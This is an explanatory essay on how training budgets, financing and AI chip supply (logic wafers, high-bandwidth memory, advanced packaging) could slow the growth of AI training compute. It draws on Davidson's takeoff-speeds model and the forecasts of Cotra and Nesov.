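# How limits on training budgets and AI chip supply could slow the growth of AI training compute

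## The difficulty gap and the part that spending plays in crossing it

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make an AI model. To make a large language model, a developer runs a training program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and each such job is called a training run. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took around 2×10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as many.

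An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of a hundred. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. But the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs cannot indefinitely outgrow the supply of chips or the money available to pay for them.

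How much a slowdown would matter depends on how much more compute AI needs. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used an economic model to estimate how many years would pass between AI that can do a fifth of human mental work and AI that can do all of it. He divided the extra training that the stronger AI needs by how fast training runs grow.

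### Effective compute and the gap

FLOP counts alone leave out much of AI's progress, because developers also get more out of each operation than they used to. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is the physical compute in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method achieves with one FLOP what took ten in 2020, a run using it has ten times the effective compute of an equally large run using the old method. "Algorithms" has to be read broadly here, because much of the gain may come from better training data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay of February 2026, argues.

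The difficulty gap (the "effective FLOP gap" in Davidson's report) is how many times more effective compute a developer needs to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. A cognitive task is anything the human brain does at work or that a person could do remotely. This includes a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe, but not fixing it. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. The AI must also be able to do the task "readily", meaning that adapting the workflow to the AI would be profitable and that an organisation could finish adapting it within a year if it made this a priority.

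The 20% figure is arbitrary. Davidson thought that AI could reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, while at 50% the economy might already have changed beyond recognition. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to workers, so AI that could readily do 20% of their tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, though he thinks anything from 1 to 8 OOMs is possible. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, his median guess for training AI to do all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also doubts that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough for a fifth of the tasks. If both guesses are right, the gap is smaller than 9 OOMs, which is the upper limit he starts from.

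He got a figure inside that range by comparing language models. GPT-3 had about 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2 (100 times the FLOP, and algorithms he took to be three times better), a jump of 2.5 OOMs. Having used both models, he guessed that going from a fifth of language tasks to all of them would take two more such jumps, or about 5 OOMs. Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores supports this guess. In it, the models master the easiest benchmark about 4 OOMs before the hardest, and jobs in the economy differ from one another more than benchmarks do.

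Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Among humans, a brain 10% larger seems to add about 4.5 IQ points. Extrapolated to a brain ten times larger, which takes 24 steps of 10%, the gain is about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. If training compute rises with the square of a model's size, a model ten times larger needs a hundred times more compute, so the gap is only 2 OOMs. Davidson calls the extrapolation heroic. It also treats ability as a single scale, although machines' abilities are very uneven. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do. This unevenness is the best reason to expect a wide gap, because it lets AI take over the tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest.

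There is also a practical argument for a narrow gap, which is that automating only part of a job is awkward. An AI that can write a presentation from a tidy plan is of little use if someone must first spend an hour formatting the plan. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 elementary tasks, where every job requires 90 of them and using AI is worthwhile only once it can do 80 of those 90. Hardly anything would be automated for a long time, and then nearly all jobs would be automated at about the same point. AI would therefore reach the 20% mark late, when it was already close to 100%.

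The estimate of 4 OOMs is a judgement about how to average conflicting clues, none of which measures the gap. It also depends on a guess about how much compute full automation would need with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement is only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson would put the gap at 2 to 3 OOMs, because less compute would separate the AI of his day from full automation. If it is 10³⁸ FLOP or more, he would say 5 to 6. When he ran his model thousands of times with randomly drawn assumptions, and threw out the draws in which AI would already have automated more of the economy than it had, the median gap was 3.3 OOMs.

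### Three sources of growth

A developer can cross the gap with better algorithms, with cheaper computing or with more money. The three multiply:

effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. A continuous rate assumes that growth compounds at every instant, so something growing at a continuous 40% a year ends the year 49% larger. In Davidson's worked example, spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. Dividing a continuous rate by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, converts it to OOMs, so 110% becomes 1.10 / 2.3, or just under 0.5 OOMs a year, which is a tripling. If a growth rate is stated as a yearly multiple, its base-ten logarithm gives the OOMs, so fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs a year.

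Davidson put historical numbers into the formula in a slide talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* Over the decade before 2023, effective compute in the largest runs grew by about 1 OOM a year. More spending contributed 0.5 of that, cheaper compute 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. The figure for algorithms agrees with Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which studied a hundred image-recognition models and found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* likewise found that efficiency gains had mattered less than the growth of compute over the previous decade.

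Spending was the largest source of growth, accounting for half of the growth in effective compute and five-sixths of the growth in physical compute. It was also the source least able to continue. At 0.5 OOMs a year, spending on the largest run rises 100,000-fold in a decade. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* cites an estimate that PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost about $10 million to train. Another ten years of growth at the same pace would lead to a run costing about $1 trillion.

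The estimates have changed since then, mainly for software. Epoch AI puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports separately, so the identity holds up well for hardware. For software, the best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

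| Source of growth | Decade before 2023, OOMs a year | Estimates of 2026, OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on the run | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Better algorithms and data | 0.4 | about 1 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| Total | about 1 | about 1.7 |

On the central guess, software has overtaken spending and now supplies more than half of the total. At the low end of the range, spending is still the largest contributor. This uncertainty matters for predicting the effect of a budget or chip limit, because such a limit acts directly only on physical compute.

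Spending may also affect the rest indirectly. The identity treats the three factors as separate, but some algorithmic improvements bring greater gains in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes it as an open question whether this is true in general. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. If the pattern is general, some of the gains listed under software in the table are a by-product of larger runs and would shrink if the runs stopped growing.

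### Where budgets and chips come in

The dollars in the formula can themselves be broken in two:

dollars spent on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × the share that the run uses

A training run can grow because the world buys more computing power or because one developer uses a larger share of it. Much of the early growth came from larger shares. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs rose about 300,000-fold, a continuous rate of 210% a year. Davidson subtracts 30 percentage points for cheaper compute and another 30 for growing world spending, which leaves 150 points, or 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, from the rising share. He calls the estimate rough, and it covers a shorter period with faster growth than the decade in his slides. Still, it implies that more than two-thirds of the increase came from concentrating chips that the world was already buying.

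A single training run cannot use more than all of the world's AI compute, and other users will want chips well before it reaches that point. Davidson puts the ceiling for one run at about a tenth. Going from 1% to 10% of the world's compute adds 1 OOM, but only once. After that, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock had been tripling. That is 0.60 OOMs a year for OpenAI and 0.48 for the world, so about a fifth of OpenAI's growth in OOMs came from its rising share and would end if that share stopped rising.

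The output of chip factories also limits the world total. If buyers want more chips than the factories can make, extra money raises prices without adding compute. Davidson simplifies this away. In his toy calculation, "world spending" means something like the number of chips in the world, and "FLOP per dollar" means the computing power of each chip, so a rise in price alone does not count as growth.

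Budgets limit spending more directly. A developer can spend only what its revenue and investors provide, so once a run costs as much as those sources can support, spending on runs can grow no faster than they do. Even with a frozen budget, physical compute would keep growing because chips keep improving. But on Epoch AI's current figures, better price-performance alone would add only 0.17 OOMs a year, about a quarter of today's pace.

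In his slides on takeoff speeds, Davidson suggested that spending could grow more slowly during the crossing after hitting "limits on budgets or limits on the # AI chips in the world". It could also grow faster if powerful actors "wake up" to the economic and strategic value of advanced AI. On balance he expected a slowdown, and tentatively assumed that spending would contribute 0.3 OOMs a year during the crossing instead of 0.5.

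Davidson expected governments of powerful nations, heads of large technology companies and militaries to wake up because he thought AI short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy, while annual investment in AI was only in the tens of billions. In the model, investment starts growing faster once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, work he calculates is worth about $3 trillion a year. Growth in spending on chip research, for instance, rises from about 4% a year to 17%. Davidson does not derive the threshold or the growth rates from what investors stand to gain. In the version of his summary published by Open Philanthropy, he lists the "hacky assumptions" about waking up among the model's limitations.

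Waking up makes people willing to pay more, which loosens the budget limit but does not add chip factories. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects chip design and manufacturing to hold back the world's compute after the wake-up, and willingness to pay to matter much less. A surge of money therefore speeds up the growth of the largest run mostly by raising its share of the world's compute. This could be decisive if the gap is small and the share is still low. If the gap is 2 OOMs and the share can rise a hundredfold, one very rich buyer could in principle cross the whole gap with chips that would have been made anyway. If the gap is 4 OOMs or more and the share is already near its ceiling, the same buyer would have to wait for more chips, better chips or better algorithms.

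Investors seem to have partly woken up already. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums cover much more than training, so they do not give the cost of any one run. It would also be hard to establish whether AI can now readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. But if much of the surge in spending comes before AI reaches the 20% mark, it leaves less room for growth during the crossing. Davidson himself noted that the surest way to prevent a sudden jump in training compute during the crossing is to have scaled up beforehand, when the systems were weaker.

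## How large training budgets can get

AI developers pay for compute with money from customers, profits from other businesses, and money from lenders and shareholders, who provide it only while they expect to profit. Budgets therefore depend partly on what AI earns now and partly on what people think it will earn later. Neither has an obvious maximum, so forecasters have had to guess how high budgets can go.

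### What a run costs

At the start of 2026, the compute for a frontier training run cost about $500 million, and the next generation of runs seemed likely to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. These sums cover a few months' use of the chips, which cost much more to buy. Leading developers trained their 2024 models on systems of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and one such system cost $4 billion to $5 billion, including networking and buildings. If the chips last four years, a run of three and a half months uses up about 7% of their working life, worth roughly $330 million.

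Limiting the cost of a training run to $200 billion allows more than ten times as much compute as limiting the cost of the system that performs it to $200 billion. Forecasters have used both kinds of limit. Financial news mostly reports capital expenditure, the money that companies spend on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Capital expenditure is larger than the cost of the training system because it also pays for the chips that serve customers and run experiments.

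### Where the money comes from

The largest buyers have relied mainly on profits from older businesses. In its latest fiscal year, Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit and generated almost $183 billion in cash from its operations, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For 2026, Amazon plans $220 billion of capital expenditure, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, or about 0.7% of world output.

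Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend a total of $495 billion that year, which S&P Global (2026) calculated was 61% more than in 2025. By October they were planning to spend $595 billion, nearly double the 2025 figure. Part of the increase covers higher prices. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July because of rising memory costs and surging demand, according to the market-research firm AlphaSense.

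Existing profits cannot fund much more spending. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI). Microsoft was the only one of the five big spenders still above zero, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects these five companies and Oracle to have negative free cash flow from operations in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, as the Chinese news outlet Jiemian reported in *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026).

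A company without spare cash can borrow or sign a long lease, which works much like a loan because the company gets the data centre now and pays for it over as long as 30 years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have promised to pay more than $3 trillion in coming years, according to a Bloomberg tally reported by the Chinese news site ifeng in *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026). Leases make up about $1.3 trillion of this and other purchases about $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its commitments of a year earlier. Some of the money will go to things unrelated to AI, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. The rest will keep AI spending high for years, but it commits cash that the companies have yet to earn.

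Lenders became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. Bond yields reached their highest level in more than 20 years, and it became much more expensive to insure against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power (Ma, 2026, *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*). AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). Debt sales vary from month to month, so these figures may overstate how much lenders pulled back. The pressure has fallen mostly on weaker borrowers. The rating agency Moody's considers the balance sheets of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft very strong but has Oracle on a negative outlook (The Daily Upside, *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*).

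Developers without an older business to fund them can sell shares. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November 2026. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If all of that went to the company, it would pay for about two years of compute and infrastructure at the third-quarter rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and would last a much shorter time if spending kept rising.

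This outside money depends on belief in future returns, and good results do not always sustain that belief. In July Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had risen 82%, but investors paid more attention to its AI spending, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026). On 30 October Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about capital expenditure.

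Ma reports an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue through 2030 to cover their capital expenditure and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Over five years, that averages $1.7 trillion a year. Davidson calculated that AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The investment could therefore pay off if AI came close to that capability, businesses deployed it, and data-centre owners captured about a sixth of the value. It would be much harder to justify if AI stayed well short of that capability.

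### The ceilings that forecasters assumed

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, a 2020 model that Davidson's work extends, forecasts when developers will be able to afford to train transformative AI. In her best guess, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows 3% a year, roughly as fast as the economy. According to Davidson's summary, published by Open Philanthropy, this slowdown begins when spending reaches about $200 billion.

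In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that effective compute in Cotra's model grows by 0.36 OOMs a year before the cap and 0.26 after it. The difference is fairly small because Cotra assumed slow growth in spending even before the cap. A cap has a much larger effect when spending contributes 0.54 OOMs a year, as it does in Epoch AI's current figures.

Davidson allows for a larger maximum, and he derives it from wages. About 60% of GDP goes to pay people for their work. If AI came to play a similar role to human brains, the world might pay a comparable share of its income to rent the chips that AI runs on. He reduces this to 10%, to leave room for the other costs of running AI and for the possibility that AI labour will be cheaper than human labour. One run could use about a tenth of that compute, so its cost could reach 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion. (The report has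 30% instead of 10% in places, which would triple the ceiling.)

He acknowledges that this is a lot of money, but argues that developers would be spending it in a world where AI already produced tens of trillions of dollars a year. They might not be able to raise it before then, but in his simulations they seldom need to, because AI usually achieves full automation before spending reaches the cap.

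Parekh puts peak investment at 0.5% of US GDP for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 2.2% for the railways. The AI build-out is at 3.6%. Under Cotra's cap, a single training run could cost nearly half as much, as a share of GDP, as all railway investment in its peak year.

Spending has risen faster than either Davidson or Cotra expected. Davidson guessed that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion, which is in line with Cotra's projection and 400 times Davidson's own figure for PaLM in 2022. At a steady growth rate, the largest run of 2025 would have cost about $100 million. Frontier runs at the start of 2026 cost an estimated $500 million, about five times as much. Different accounting methods may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

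### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scaling of AI training, argued in 2025 that money would run short much sooner. OpenAI used about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips to train GPT-4 in 2022, and it was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Nesov estimated that the computing power of OpenAI's largest training system would therefore grow 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

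Part of the increase in compute came from better chips, but much of it came from higher spending. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov put the Abilene system at $22 billion to $28 billion, so costs grew about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered $140 billion borderline plausible, but thought $770 billion was probably impossible unless AI had by then become capable enough to earn far more.

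His reason was the size of the market. A company that sells something mildly useful to nearly everyone in the world can earn on the order of $100 billion a year, as the existing technology giants do. If AI did not get much better than it was in 2025, the winning AI companies might earn a similar amount. If it did, the relevant market would be some portion of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year.

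In the pessimistic case, the cost of a training system stops growing, and compute can increase only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, that is 3.7 times slower than before. The computing power of the largest system would have risen about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

In the discussion, one critic replied that Nesov had overstated the slowdown by considering only money. Training compute also equals the computing power per unit of chip area, multiplied by the chip area that factories make, the share that one run uses and the length of the run. The critic guessed that chip production could grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together. The critic also argued that if demand weakened, Nvidia would have to cut its prices, so a flat budget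 would buy more. Nesov answered that avoidable profit margins are at most about 60% of a system's cost, and that removing them, which could happen only once, would save less than three of the 22 years.

Nesov did concede, though, that training budgets could keep growing, because AI would go on spreading through the economy even if it stopped improving, and the largest companies would slowly get richer. Allowing for this, he accepted growth of about 1.55-fold a year and moved the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. He also expected a bust in the early 2030s like the one that followed the telecoms boom around 2000, with bankruptcies and then faster growth from a lower base. The largest projects in the telecoms boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford only three or four times as much per year.

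Another reply was that a forecast of spending should start with a forecast of revenue, because nobody can measure the future market for AI, whereas companies see what last year's data centres earned before they commit to next year's. On this view, Nesov's arithmetic still holds and his conclusion is conditional, as he intended. Spending stalls in 2028 only if revenue has not grown enough by then.

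Nesov's limit applies to the cost of the whole training system, so the limit on the cost of a single run is much lower. If a $140 billion system lasts four years, a run of three and a half months on it costs about $10 billion. The table shows how long training costs would take to reach each ceiling if they were $500 million at the start of 2026 and rose 3.5-fold a year.

| Forecaster | Highest cost of one run | Years to reach it |
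|---|---|---|
| Nesov, if AI revenue disappoints | about $10 billion | 2.4 |
| Cotra | about $200 billion | 4.8 |
| Davidson | about $1 trillion | 6.1 |

The highest ceiling is a hundred times the lowest, but spending would reach the two less than four years apart. Whether society would spend 0.25% or 1% of its output on a training run therefore makes little difference to when growth must slow. On the current trend, even Davidson's very generous limit would stop the rise in spending by early 2032.

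### What a flat budget does

Nesov assumed that each new training system replaces the one before it, so growth in training compute falls to the rate of price-performance improvement as soon as budgets stop rising. If buyers kept their old chips and added new ones, growth would slow more gradually.

Suppose the world's compute stock, the total computing power of all AI chips, has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3. Buyers added 2 units that year. If spending stays flat and price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, somewhat less than it has recently, the same money buys 2.6 units the next year and the stock rises to 5.6.

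| Year | Units added | Stock at end of year | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of rising spending | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0-fold |
| First flat year | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.9-fold |
| Second flat year | 3.4 | 9.0 | 1.6-fold |
| Third flat year | 4.4 | 13.4 | 1.5-fold |

By the tenth year, annual growth has fallen to 1.32-fold, and it approaches 1.3-fold after that. The stock grows about 4.5-fold in the first three years, compared with 27-fold if it had kept tripling every year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the flat budget removes a little over half of the growth. The slowdown would be somewhat sharper if some chips wore out or their owners switched them off.

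Compute growth can slow even while spending rises. To keep the stock tripling, buyers must add three times as much compute each year as the year before. With price-performance improving 1.3-fold a year, spending must then rise about 2.3-fold a year. The research firm TrendForce expects capital expenditure by nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It expects a further 60% rise in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion. Under the assumptions above, a 60% rise in spending would increase the stock 2.4-fold in the first year instead of tripling it. Capital expenditure also pays for buildings and power, so it is only a rough guide to chip purchases. Still, compute growth could slow in 2027 even though budgets look likely to rise sharply.

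### Whether AI can earn its own budget

The main objection to any fixed ceiling on training budgets is that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the next, larger training run. A good deal of evidence from 2026 supports the claim about revenue. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Revenue at Google's cloud business, which sells much besides AI, grew 63% in the first quarter to $20 billion, and its backlog of orders nearly doubled in three months to $462 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

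The second half is weaker. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, so its revenue covered slightly less than half of the roughly $21 billion it spent. Its revenue was also growing a little more slowly than the cost of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI estimates rises 3.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, and training made up a large part of its costs, OpenAI would need more money from investors each year. Its growth may also have slowed. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two months is a short time, however, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

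The evidence for Nesov's forecast is mixed. OpenAI alone already earns half of the $100 billion a year that he thought a winning AI company might naturally earn if the technology stopped improving. Budgets have also outgrown his assumptions. When he wrote, the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion of capital expenditure a year, and he assumed that a training system could cost two years' worth. The four largest buyers' plans for 2026 alone range from up to $145 billion at Meta to $220 billion at Amazon, so a $140 billion system in 2028 is well within their means.

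Even a $770 billion training system in 2030 is now conceivable. It would take two years of spending at $385 billion a year, which Amazon would reach in 2028 if it increased its budget by about a third each year. But Amazon would have to spend all of that on the one system and build nothing for its cloud customers, whose payments help fund the expansion. With negative free cash flow, it would probably also need to borrow. The 2026 figures suggest that Nesov's slowdown could come a year or two later than he expected, but they do not show that AI revenue can prevent it.

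A financing squeeze might also spread spending over more years instead of ending it. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) reports that one Wall Street strategist considers the new constraints "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". Slower growth in 2027 could leave companies with less debt and more room to spend in 2028, which would lower peak spending and postpone the limit.

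The largest buyers still want more compute than they can get. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that even $220 billion would not buy enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027.

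## How fast the world can make AI chips

Leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). An AI chip combines several specialised parts, each from only one or a few suppliers, so output can grow only as fast as the supply of the scarcest part.

### Making an AI chip

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design AI chips but rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC produces nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain in China.

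TSMC prints many copies of a circuit on a 12-inch silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into dozens of logic dies, the pieces that do a chip's arithmetic. Current AI chips use TSMC's 5nm and 3nm processes. The 3nm process is newer and fits more circuitry into the same area. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer at about $17,500 for 5nm and $20,000 for 3nm. Printing such fine patterns requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

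A logic die needs data quickly, and it gets that data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. AI companies need more HBM each year because they buy more chips and each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

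TSMC then joins the parts together, a step called advanced packaging. In its CoWoS process (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), the logic dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose wiring is much denser than ordinary packaging allows. A failure at this stage can ruin both the logic dies and the memory. Packaging starts about eight weeks before the finished chip goes on sale.

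### Which parts ran short

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that in 2025, AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory, measured by value. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

The companies do not publish these figures, so the researchers estimated them from financial accounts and analysts' reports. To find the supply of logic wafers, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3nm and 5nm processes by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity, so they scaled up the result to cover the rest and got 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For packaging, they used analysts' figures for TSMC's monthly capacity, which came to about 600,000 wafers over the year. For memory, they started from Micron's estimate of the size of the market and got $31.6 billion.

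They estimated demand for each part by taking the estimated number of chips each designer had sold, adding the finished and half-finished chips that Nvidia and AMD were holding, and multiplying by the amount of the part in each chip. They assigned each part to the months when the factories probably used it, since a chip goes on sale weeks or months later. Many of these inputs are uncertain. For instance, designers report revenue but not the number of chips they sell, and TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity.

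Two months later, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gave somewhat different figures, putting the four designers' share of packaging at 80 to 85% after TSMC's expansion in 2025 and their share of advanced logic at 11%. Packaging had been in shortest supply in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added capacity, memory became scarcer, and in the second half of 2025 the four designers used nearly all of the world's supply. In both sets of estimates, logic was by far the least constrained of the three.

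AI companies can get more logic dies without waiting for new factories, because most advanced logic wafers go into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and AI chip designers can outbid the companies that make those. A single buyer can take most of the supply of one type of chip, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90% of TSMC's 3nm output. If AI chips use 12% of advanced wafers, AI chip production could in principle rise about eightfold before it used all of those wafers.

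Packaging has no such reserve, because AI chips already take most of the capacity, so TSMC has to build more. High-bandwidth memory also has few uses outside AI, but its makers can convert production lines from ordinary memory. According to Epoch AI, much of the growth in 2024 came from these conversions. Buyers of phones, cars and game consoles bore part of the cost through higher memory prices in 2025. Once memory makers have converted the lines they can spare, they will have to build new plants to expand production further.

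The reserve of logic wafers is also smaller than it looks from AI's 12% share, because AI chips are moving to the newer 3nm process. AI used about 400,000 wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 1.4 million 3nm wafers worldwide that year. If every AI chip made in 2025 had needed 3nm wafers, AI would have used 28% of them and competed with Apple and other phone makers for the rest.

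### The shortage in 2026

In December 2025, Micron's executive vice president called the memory shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. By May 2026, all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Suppliers benefit from talk of scarcity because it supports prices, but customers would be unlikely to make such offers if they could get memory another way.

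TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that the company later increased its investment in 3nm production, and that its chief executive, C.C. Wei, warned that shortages would continue into 2027 and beyond.

At TSMC's annual meeting in June, Wei said that supply restrictions were "everywhere". The company was short of chipmaking equipment and factory space, and the equipment makers blamed shortages of components from their suppliers (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Wei still expected supply and demand to balance eventually, partly because PC makers could get by with less memory.

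By the third quarter of 2026, logic chips were no longer plentiful. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3nm process, its newer 2nm process and its advanced packaging were in short supply. Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity, although Amazon had secured more 3nm production for its own AI chips.

TSMC's expansion of its packaging lines has slowed, according to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI. The growth rates here are calculated from the midpoints of the estimated ranges.

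| End of year | Packaging capacity, wafers a month | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4-fold |

The supply of computing power can grow faster than packaging capacity because newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Still, if packaging capacity grows 1.4-fold a year, the computing power from each packaged wafer would have to rise 1.8-fold a year to keep total production of computing power growing 2.5-fold.

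### Yearly production and the stock

Researchers measure yearly chip production, and the compute stock it adds to, in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these from the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as Nvidia's H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This compares the chips' specifications, and their performance in real work can differ.

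By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. This implies that they made about 13 million in 2025. Production had grown 2.7-fold, so it must have been about 5 million in 2024. If installation took three months, owners had probably put about 16 million of the 20 million into operation by the end of 2025.

The stock of AI chips can grow faster than production for a while if it starts small. On these figures, it was about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so the large output of 2024 and 2025 multiplied it quickly. If production keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that rate. A slowdown in the stock's growth from threefold to 2.5-fold would therefore not indicate new problems in chip production.

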